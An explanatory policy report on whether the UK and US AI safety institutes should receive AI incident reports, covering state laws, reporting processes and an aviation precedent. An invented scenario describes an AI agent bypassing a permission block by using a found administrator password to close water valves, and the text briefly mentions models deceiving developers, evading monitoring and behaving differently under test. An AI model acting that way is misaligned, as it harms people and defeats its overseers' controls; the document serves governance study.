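# AI safety and security institutes as recipients of AI incident reports

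## What are AI safety institutes, and what does receiving an incident report involve?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, does research on their risks and helps to develop technical standards for them. The first two appeared in the United Kingdom and the United States in the same week of November 2023, around an international AI safety summit hosted by the British government. Neither had any power over the companies whose models it would study. Someone in government has to hear about it when an AI system causes harm or nearly does, and these institutes are one candidate because they employ people who understand the models.

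### The two founding institutes

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan presented the British institute as a more permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team only a few months old. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and setting up voluntary channels for companies, researchers and governments to share information. DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according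 to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

The Commerce Department placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department listed the institute's tasks as developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. Within a year, the institute was testing major models before release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The department created the institute by administrative decision, without an act of Congress. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the department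 could therefore change the institute's scope or abolish it just as easily.

Both bodies changed their names and missions in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. In June, NIST (2025) announced that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. The American body now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still more convenient. It has the new name because the federal government now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

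Like its British counterpart, CAISI is not a regulator. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it". NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and evaluations of models that may threaten national security, but not receiving incident reports.

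In one recent example of this testing, the company Scale AI, under a partnership with CAISI, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and put them to about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best of them about two thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

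### Incidents, near misses and other kinds of report

The chemistry result is a finding about what models can do, whereas an incident is something that has happened. An invented case helps show the difference.

A water company uses an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) to schedule repairs. One night a permission setting blocks the agent from the valve controls. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in and closes two valves for a repair, which leaves a care home without water for three hours. The model's developer then searches its logs and learns that the same model had logged in with a password it had found at a bakery chain, without causing damage, and had tried to do the same at a law firm, where the password had expired.

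What happened at the water company was an AI incident in the ordinary sense, an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Raunak and Cihon (2026), two NIST officials, proposed a working definition in nearly those words in *AI Incident Management*. They distinguished such incidents from attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model. The events at the bakery and the law firm were near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Some schemes count near misses as incidents too. Wei and Heim (2025) do so in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, while noting that no consensus definition existed when they wrote.

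An incident can also be defined without requiring that anyone outside be harmed. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a separate body from CAISI) published voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits the operator has set. Under this definition, the bakery login is a full incident, and only the law firm's case is, arguably, a near miss. A developer could therefore truthfully report one incident under a harm-based scheme and two under this one from the same logs.

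An institute may also receive two other kinds of report. A dangerous capability report describes what a model could do. Testers would have written one if they had found, a month earlier, that this model searches for passwords in simulated networks. A software vulnerability report describes a flaw that someone could exploit, such as a bug that lets any employee's password open every valve. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of a system and may last for years, from an incident, which is an event with a date and often a victim.

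The difference affects what the recipient must do. A vulnerability usually calls for a repair, and for discretion until the repair is ready, while an incident may call for helping the people affected. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US civilian agencies separate procedures for the two. The difference also affects what companies are willing to share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, runs a channel for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as continuous and running in every direction, and an incident report as a formal, one-way notice to an authority within a set time. It warns governments against rules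 under which an informal exchange accidentally triggers a duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in this advice because they would be under that duty, but an engineer who fears triggering it may well say less.

### What a recipient does with a report

The water company's manager now wants to tell the government, which needs a way to receive the report. This is called *intake*, and it includes an address, a form, a deadline and someone to read reports, even on a Sunday. Setting it up is mostly a matter of organisation. For cyber incidents, the US Department of Homeland Security has recommended a model form, a single portal and follow-up with victims after the first report, according to SecurityWeek. Law matters mainly for whether anyone has to report. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents under a 2014 statute, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification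 Guidelines* apply. The October 2026 guidance for AI developers includes notifying government among its ten practices, but it is voluntary.

Intake also determines how much the recipient can learn about an event. In the invented case, the developer has the logs, the water company has the pressure readings, and only the care home knows how three hours without water affected its residents. There is some evidence from aviation that extra sources are useful. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

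The next step is *triage*, sorting reports by urgency and by who should handle them. The person doing it needs some technical knowledge to notice that the water company's report is urgent even though the taps are running again, because the same model is still at work for other customers. A common severity scale would also help, and NIST, NSA and CISA list one as future work. Where triage is weak, more reports can leave a recipient worse informed. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies* reports that Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, an association of banks, told a hearing that CISA was "deluged with information that's not helpful to them". Banks have their own reasons to want fewer forms, but any recipient of many reports would face the problem she described.

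*Verification* means checking that the event happened as the reporter described it. An engineer reads the agent's logs, then perhaps runs the same model in a copy of the water company's system to see whether it searches for passwords again. Both jobs need people who know how such models behave. If the developer sends a two-page summary and declines to share the logs, the recipient needs statutory power to demand them. Without that power, it can only ask again.

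*Analysis* means looking for the cause of an incident and for a pattern across incidents. The water company may just have left a password exposed. But taken together, the incidents at the water company, the bakery and the law firm suggest that the model tends to behave this way, possibly because its training rewarded finished tasks. This step is the most technical and the least developed. Wei and Heim judge that the investigation of AI incidents is still immature, and that existing public databases, filled largely by volunteers and researchers outside the companies, often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the work still to do.

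Few recipients can act on everything they learn, so they need *referral*, which means passing a report to a body with the power or expertise to deal with it. The valves may concern a water regulator, the stolen login a cybersecurity agency, and a breach of an AI safety law whoever enforces that law. Recipients need to be organised enough to know whom to contact, and they may need legal authority to share material that a company supplied in confidence. Preferably, that authority is in place before the first report arrives.

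If the agent is still closing valves in other towns, *emergency coordination* starts as soon as triage has flagged the report and runs alongside the analysis and everything else. This can involve many people. In a draft of the US national cyber response plan, CISA (2024) divided the work into four lines of effort: technical help for the victims' systems, pursuit of the attacker, intelligence, and the victim's own handling of the damage. This scheme doesn't fit an AI agent well, since there may be no attacker to pursue and the developer is best able to stop the harm. Most developers would presumably switch off an agent that was cutting off water, but somebody needs the authority to order it if one refuses.

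Written plans are of limited help in such efforts. After a national exercise, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) found that the federal mechanisms for coordination "are not well understood" and that established relationships are key to coordinating well. The second finding is a reason to choose a recipient that already works with developers. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned that a duty to report is no substitute for the capacity to respond.

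After the emergency, the water company will want to know whether it can turn the agent back on. Once the analysis exists, *feedback to the reporter* requires no law and little engineering, only staff with time to write back. Hogsett asked for a regular feedback loop in the same testimony. A company that hears nothing after its first report has little reason to put effort into a second.

*Publication* lets everyone else who runs similar agents learn from the incident. An editor with technical knowledge has to judge how much detail the report can give defenders before it starts to help attackers, and the law may limit what the recipient can reveal about the companies involved. The bakery, which wasn't harmed, might prefer to be left out entirely.

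### Learning and accountability

Governments collect incident reports for learning and accountability. Learning helps other water companies avoid a similar incident, and accountability means that whoever is responsible for the three-hour incident at the care home has to put things right or pay a penalty. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, observe that a single system rarely serves both purposes because they call for opposite designs. Companies will submit fewer voluntary reports if the office that receives them can also fine them.

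The law firm's case is the kind that would go unreported if the recipient might treat it as evidence of negligence. Only the developer knows about it, no one was harmed, no customer complained, and a careful lawyer would advise saying nothing. But an analyst would need the case to see that the water company's incident was not isolated. Reports are therefore more likely to produce learning if they go to a recipient that has the skill to read the logs and no power to impose penalties, which roughly describes the institutes. DSIT suggested a similar role in 2023, when it said the British institute might act as a "trusted intermediary" and support a process through which academics and the public could report harms.

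A different office is better suited to holding developers accountable. Accountability starts from the harm, which the victims already know about, and it cannot depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, since those with the most to hide are the most likely to stay silent. A few well-proven cases are more useful for this purpose than many candid anecdotes. The office must be able to demand the logs, establish a breach to a legal standard and impose a consequence.

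The FAA is an exception to this division. It is a regulator with the power to punish, yet Wei and Heim count at least eight separate voluntary programmes that it runs for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others in the industry. Candour therefore depends on a believable promise about what will happen to the report, which an enforcer can sometimes make. By the same reasoning, an institute's lack of powers does not guarantee candour. If the institute routinely forwards reports to an agency that can fine the sender, a developer has much the same reason to keep quiet as if it had written to that agency directly.

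## Who must be told about AI incidents today?

As of December 2026, California's is the only American law in force that requires developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents to government. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 and name other state bodies. Neither the US federal government nor the United Kingdom imposes a comparable duty, while developers in the European Union report to the EU AI Office. No American or British law names CAISI or AISI as a recipient, so what they learn about incidents depends on what developers and other officials choose to tell them.

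### What the three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. Its duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Illinois went ahead despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

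| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and also the Attorney General |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Critical safety incident, same definition |
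| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
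| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state public records law | Exempt from the state public records law | Exempt from the state public records law |
| Annual summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

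All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four parts. Two parts require death or bodily injury, caused either by loss of control of a frontier model or by someone accessing, altering or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Another part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The remaining part requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it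 and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of these laws would require a report about the water company's agent from the previous section. Nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the water company's controls rather than the developer's. The logins at the bakery and the law firm are even further from the threshold. If a resident of the care home had died, the developer would probably have had to report a loss of control, although none of the three laws defines that phrase.

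California's legislators deliberately narrowed which AI incidents must be reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists their concessions to the bill's opponents. They limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first concession reduces what the state can learn from incidents more than it reduces developers' accountability, because a state office won't receive reports of near misses except when a model deceives its developer.

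The duty to report falls on any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The water company has no duty to report, but it could use the channel that each state must also open to the public. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly both limited the penalties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but faces no such penalty if it doesn't. For any company above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty (McGuireWoods, 2025).

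California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start earlier, once the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. For the most urgent cases, all three laws set a 24-hour deadline and require the developer to decide which authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority may not be the office designated to receive AI incident reports, so the office may hear about the worst incidents after another authority does.

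The states' forms require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The recipient must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. New York's act also lets its office write rules that require more, and gives information gathered after an incident as an example.

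The same offices also receive something closer to a dangerous capability report. Large developers must send them, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summary might cover the chance that an unreleased model circumvents the company's oversight. Reading it well takes much the same expertise as testing models, which is the institutes' main work.

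### Why emergency and financial agencies?

In the legislative record, the states gave clearer reasons for wanting reports than for choosing these recipients. In SB 53 the California Legislature found that timely reporting lets government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the purpose was to make sure severe events are tracked and addressed in time. An emergency office is a reasonable choice if the main aim is to respond, since it already coordinates police, hospitals and utilities, but neither document compares it with other possible recipients.

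In practice, the reports seem to go to cybersecurity staff. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page hosts the portal for incident reports and quarterly risk summaries. Those staff would be well placed to understand a theft of model weights, but less familiar with the problem of a model that deceives its developer.

New York's legislators copied California's finding but shortened it to say that reporting allows the government to "monitor effectively", with no mention of responding. This fits their choice of recipient, the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Since 2017 the department has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, which may be one reason the legislators chose it, although the act's findings do not mention this. Government Technology describes the new office's job as advancing transparency, assessing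 large developers and issuing annual reports, which is closer to supervision than to emergency work. The office can charge large developers for its running costs, as can the agency in Illinois.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording and kept several of the original provisions.

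Illinois followed California in choosing an emergency agency, and added the attorney general as a second recipient. In the remarks Capitol News Illinois quotes from the signing, Pritzker spoke about Congress's failure to act but not about the choice of agency. None of the three laws names CAISI, because a state legislature cannot assign work to a federal agency.

The choice of recipient also determines how easily a report reaches the attorney general, who in all three states can punish the developer that sent it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report at the same time as the agency. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general. California allows its Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't require it to. A developer's lawyer would probably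 assume in each state that the attorney general may eventually read the report. The exemptions from public records laws prevent journalists and competitors from obtaining reports, but they don't prevent the state's own lawyers from seeing them.

These provisions for sharing reports give CAISI an indirect way to receive them. California and Illinois explicitly allow officials to send reports to the federal government, and New York allows transfers to "other governmental entities". Officials in California and Illinois must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Both states also protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they take certain serious concerns to a federal authority, which presumably includes CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department. A state office or one of these employees could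 therefore lawfully tell CAISI about an incident, but neither is required to.

### How a federal body could become the recipient in California

SB 53 also has a clause that could make a federal body a recipient of incident reports without new state legislation. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require anyone to report to California.

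The inclusion of guidance documents matters for CAISI, which publishes guidance but cannot make binding rules. CAISI could, for example, issue guidance asking developers to report critical safety incidents to it within ten days. If California designated that guidance, a developer could declare that it intended to comply with SB 53's reporting section by following it. The developer would then send its reports to CAISI, and California would treat it as compliant to the extent that it met the standard in the guidance. The developer could later withdraw the declaration, and California would have to revoke the designation if the guidance no longer met the conditions.

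This arrangement is unusual because it gives legal force to a voluntary document. Under SB 53, a developer that has made the declaration and then fails to follow the federal standard violates state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. CAISI would receive the reports without gaining any powers of its own, and California would handle enforcement. The weakness is that California wouldn't automatically get copies of the reports. Its attorney general would have to find out from someone else that a report was late or missing, and the state's annual summary would cover fewer reports.

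New York's act closes that gap. It has nearly the same clause, but a developer that uses it must send the state office a copy of each report when it reports to the federal authorities. In Illinois, the state's agency must designate the federal documents that qualify, and a document qualifies only if it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits comparable to those the Illinois act requires from 2028. Under the CAISI guidance imagined above, federal reports would therefore replace state reports in California and supplement them in New York, while nothing would change in Illinois.

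The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 on incident response is an obvious candidate to stand in for California's reporting rule because it recommends notifying government, but listing notification as good practice may not be enough. California's emergency office would have to judge whether the guidance matched the state rule's defined trigger, named recipient and deadline. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether the option to follow federal rules protects these state laws from a challenge under the president's December 2025 executive order on state AI regulation. The bills in Congress would establish a federal recipient more directly, by statute.

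### What federal and British law require

No federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. KPMG expects that the three state laws could become a de facto national standard in place of federal legislation. Existing federal reporting duties depend on the product or the victim. Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, whether or not the devices contain AI. A 2022 statute directs CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. If those rules covered the invented water company, it would have to report, but its report might not mention which model the agent ran on.

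British law similarly has no general duty to report AI incidents and none that names AISI. A company that suffers a personal data breach must usually tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent caused it. Operators of essential services have duties to their own regulators. These rules can cover the consequences of an AI incident, but they split the evidence by sector. The water regulator would learn about the care home, and the data regulator might learn about the bakery's customer records if the agent had read any. Neither would have a particular reason to connect the two incidents. The developer would be the only company able to see that the same model was involved, and it would have no duty to tell anyone.

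The institutes' voluntary agreements with developers do not fill this gap, because they mainly cover testing. A developer may well tell government testers about an incident while they are working together on a model. But the developer decides when and how much to disclose, and can legally say nothing.

### How many reports have there been?

California's duty to report incidents has been in force for eleven months, but Cal OES gives no count of reports on the page that hosts its portal. The law requires annual summaries from January 2027, with the information anonymised and aggregated. KPMG estimates that only a few companies may currently meet the laws' thresholds for computing power and revenue, which will make anonymity difficult. If one company has reported a single incident, almost any detail could identify the company. The summary must also leave out whatever would compromise trade secrets,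 cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so it may contain little more than a count of reports. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the reporting criteria are so narrow that a year with many troubling events could produce no reportable ones.

Few other countries have gone further. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that only six (25%) had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, while 16 had such arrangements for setting and updating AI standards. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the assessment in November 2026. Zeng Yi (Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led it, with contributors from universities,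 standards bodies, safety organisations and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

The researchers used public information available by 31 August 2026. They answered yes-or-no questions about each country, then placed it in one of five tiers for each of 22 indicators. To reach one of the top two tiers for incident reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and official records, published since 2024, of specific incidents it had received or handled. General cybersecurity and data protection rules did not count, so the British and American duties described above would not have helped.

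This is a demanding test, and it measures openness as well as capacity, so a government that received many reports in confidence but published nothing about them would fail. Zeng and colleagues warn that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it, and that their results do not extend to countries outside the sample. They also counted EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, so the six countries may represent fewer than six independent schemes. The criteria do not depend on which body receives the reports, so a country could score equally well with a technical institute, a regulator or an emergency office in that role.

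## What do the institutes offer as receivers?

Although no American or British law requires incident reports to go to the institutes, policy researchers were considering them as recipients in 2024. One group interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia that year about how the US government should learn of dangerous capabilities in AI models. The group proposed a central office that would collect reports from developers and independent researchers, judge how serious they were and pass them to agencies able to respond. They took the idea from coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* is a shorter version of the proposal, written for Congress.

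### Choosing an office in 2024

The researchers wanted the office to have four qualities:

- *Technical expertise*: staff who understand how developers test models, what the best models can do and how they might cause harm.
- *Connectedness*: relationships of trust with AI companies and with the agencies that would respond.
- *Impartiality*: funding and staffing that keep any one party from having too much influence.
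- *Security*: the ability to keep descriptions of dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them.

The list does not include power over companies. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also asked for security, competence and independence, but instead of connectedness they asked for "governance capacity", which includes the legal authority to carry out a policy response. The institutes have good connections but no such authority, so they fit the first list much better than the second. Kolt and colleagues still named both institutes as possible recipients, and suggested that different bodies might receive different kinds of information. Three of the ten researchers did this work at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting.

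The coordinated disclosure proposal compared four federal agencies.

| Agency | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Already received capability reports from developers; knows AI hardware from running export controls | Poorly placed to share reports widely across government; the legal basis for requiring them was open to challenge |
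| US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), Commerce Department | Expertise in AI safety; not part of a regulator, so companies may worry less; experience of leading a consortium of companies and civil society groups | Doubts about whether NIST had enough funding |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Runs information sharing on cyber threats; works with private companies; its department also covers weapons of mass destruction and disasters | None listed |
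| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to classified test facilities; links to the nuclear security agency | Much smaller than the others |

The researchers who set out the case for the institute did not, in the end, recommend it as the recipient. In the long version of the proposal, they found no obvious home for the office. In the version for Congress, they chose BIS, with a budget of about $8 million a year, mainly because a 2023 executive order already required developers to report to it. They gave the institute a supporting role, in which it would help the government test models and temporarily lead the response to any threat that no other agency covered.

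Their main reason for preferring BIS no longer applies, because the federal government has rescinded the executive order, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That makes the institute a stronger candidate than it was. But the institute has since changed its name twice and its mission at least once, so the researchers' assessment of its strengths needs rechecking.

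They were also writing about capability reports. The Federation of American Scientists called incident reporting valuable but separate, because an early warning system aims to act before any incident occurs. A developer filing a capability report admits only that its model could misbehave, but in a report about the water company it would admit that a care home lost its water, which the care home's lawyers would want to know. Companies therefore have more to fear from reporting incidents, and they probably care more about who receives the reports.

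### What access to the models adds

If the developer of the water company's agent sends its report to CAISI, and CAISI tested the same model before its release, an analyst there can try to reproduce the failure. She builds a simulated water network, blocks the agent's access to the valve controls, leaves an administrator's password in a shared folder and assigns the repair. Then she runs the task a few hundred times. If the agent uses the password in one run out of ten, the incident was not a fluke, and other customers should hear about it soon. She can then look for what leads the agent to use the password by changing one detail at a time, for example by removing the deadline or adding an instruction never to use other people's passwords.

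She may also have a non-public version of the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Running the same task on both versions helps to locate the fault. If the agent takes the password equally often with and without safeguards, the safeguards do nothing to prevent this behaviour. If it takes the password only without them, the safeguards normally work and something at the water company must have defeated them.

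The next step is to try the task on other companies' models. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that models from different developers may share a weakness. Researchers have found, for example, that a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) written for one language model can work on many others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore called for a way to send findings about one model to everyone else who may need to act on them, and suggested that the same channel could carry incident reports.

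Anyone with an account can repeat the test on models already on sale, but few outsiders can run it on unreleased models or on versions without safeguards, and a developer normally can't test its competitors' unreleased models at all. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Of everything the institutes offer, the ability to test such models is probably the hardest for another recipient to copy. An emergency office or an attorney general would have to hire the expertise and would still need developers to grant access.

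To recreate the incident, an analyst with access to the model still needs the agent's instructions, software tools and logs, which belong to the developer and the water company. A negative result is also weak evidence. If the agent never takes the password in 300 runs, the model may be safe, or the simulation may lack some detail that mattered, or the developer may have updated the model since the incident. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

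A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model for a security evaluation may also object, for commercial reasons, to CAISI using it to investigate a rival's incident, particularly if the investigation shows that both models have the same fault. NIST's announcement does not address this kind of use.

### What the developers have agreed to

CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

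In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the changes reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements now allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These terms are a good sign for two of the qualities on the 2024 list. Developers are unlikely to give models that lack safeguards to an office whose security they distrust, and CAISI now has regular contact with national security experts elsewhere in government.

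Neither announcement mentions incidents. The 2026 announcement comes closest, stating that the agreements "support information-sharing" for voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The commerce secretary also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, though the stated purposes are testing, research and best practices. The announcements only summarise the agreements, so one of the agreements could contain a clause about incidents. NIST also described the agreements as flexible, which suggests that the parties could add such a clause without drawing up new agreements.

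More recent voluntary arrangements don't obviously fill the gap. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September six companies signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they have since promised. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments do not include telling the government about incidents.

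CAISI's connections are also uneven. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but neither appears in NIST's two announcements. The agreements connect CAISI only with developers. The water company and the care home hold evidence that the developer lacks, but they have no relationship with CAISI and might never have heard of it.

The UK government's access to models also began with promises about testing. According to Kolt and colleagues, some developers promised to give it early or priority access for research and safety purposes, so that it could build better evaluations.

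### Do companies tell a non-regulator more?

The 2024 proposal suggested that companies may have fewer concerns about reporting to the institute because NIST is not a regulator. This was offered as a plausible guess, without data. The best-known precedent for reporting to a body other than the regulator is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator, the FAA.

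The system began after an accident in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised some protection from penalties. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, and within a year NASA had taken over receiving and analysing the reports.

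A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and adds reports to a public database.

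Two protections encourage people to report. The first is confidentiality. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which fall outside the programme. The second is limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported to NASA within ten days and had no other FAA violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

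NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. This shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers to a body that can't punish them. It is much harder to say how much NASA's lack of power contributes to this. A pilot who has just strayed into the wrong airspace gains protection by filing, and would have good reason to file whoever received the report. People also use the FAA's own voluntary programmes, so they will report to a regulator on the right terms. The move to NASA in 1976 is some evidence that the recipient itself matters, since the FAA had already offered protection from penalties and still thought NASA would do better. But the FAA's earlier programme was too short-lived for a fair comparison.

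An AI institute would lack most of what makes the aviation system work:

- **A regulator that makes the promise.** The immunity comes from the FAA, which gives up some of its own power to punish. CAISI has no penalties to waive, and it can't bind California's attorney general or a court hearing the care home's claim. The 2024 researchers gave an example of how far this problem extends. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may commit a crime by receiving the answer, and telling a friendly institute about it would not change that.
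- **A crowd to hide in.** NASA can conceal one pilot among hundreds of thousands. The Federation of American Scientists expected most early capability reports to come from five to ten companies, and the same companies would presumably send most reports about frontier models' incidents. Removing the company's name would hide very little from anyone who follows the industry.
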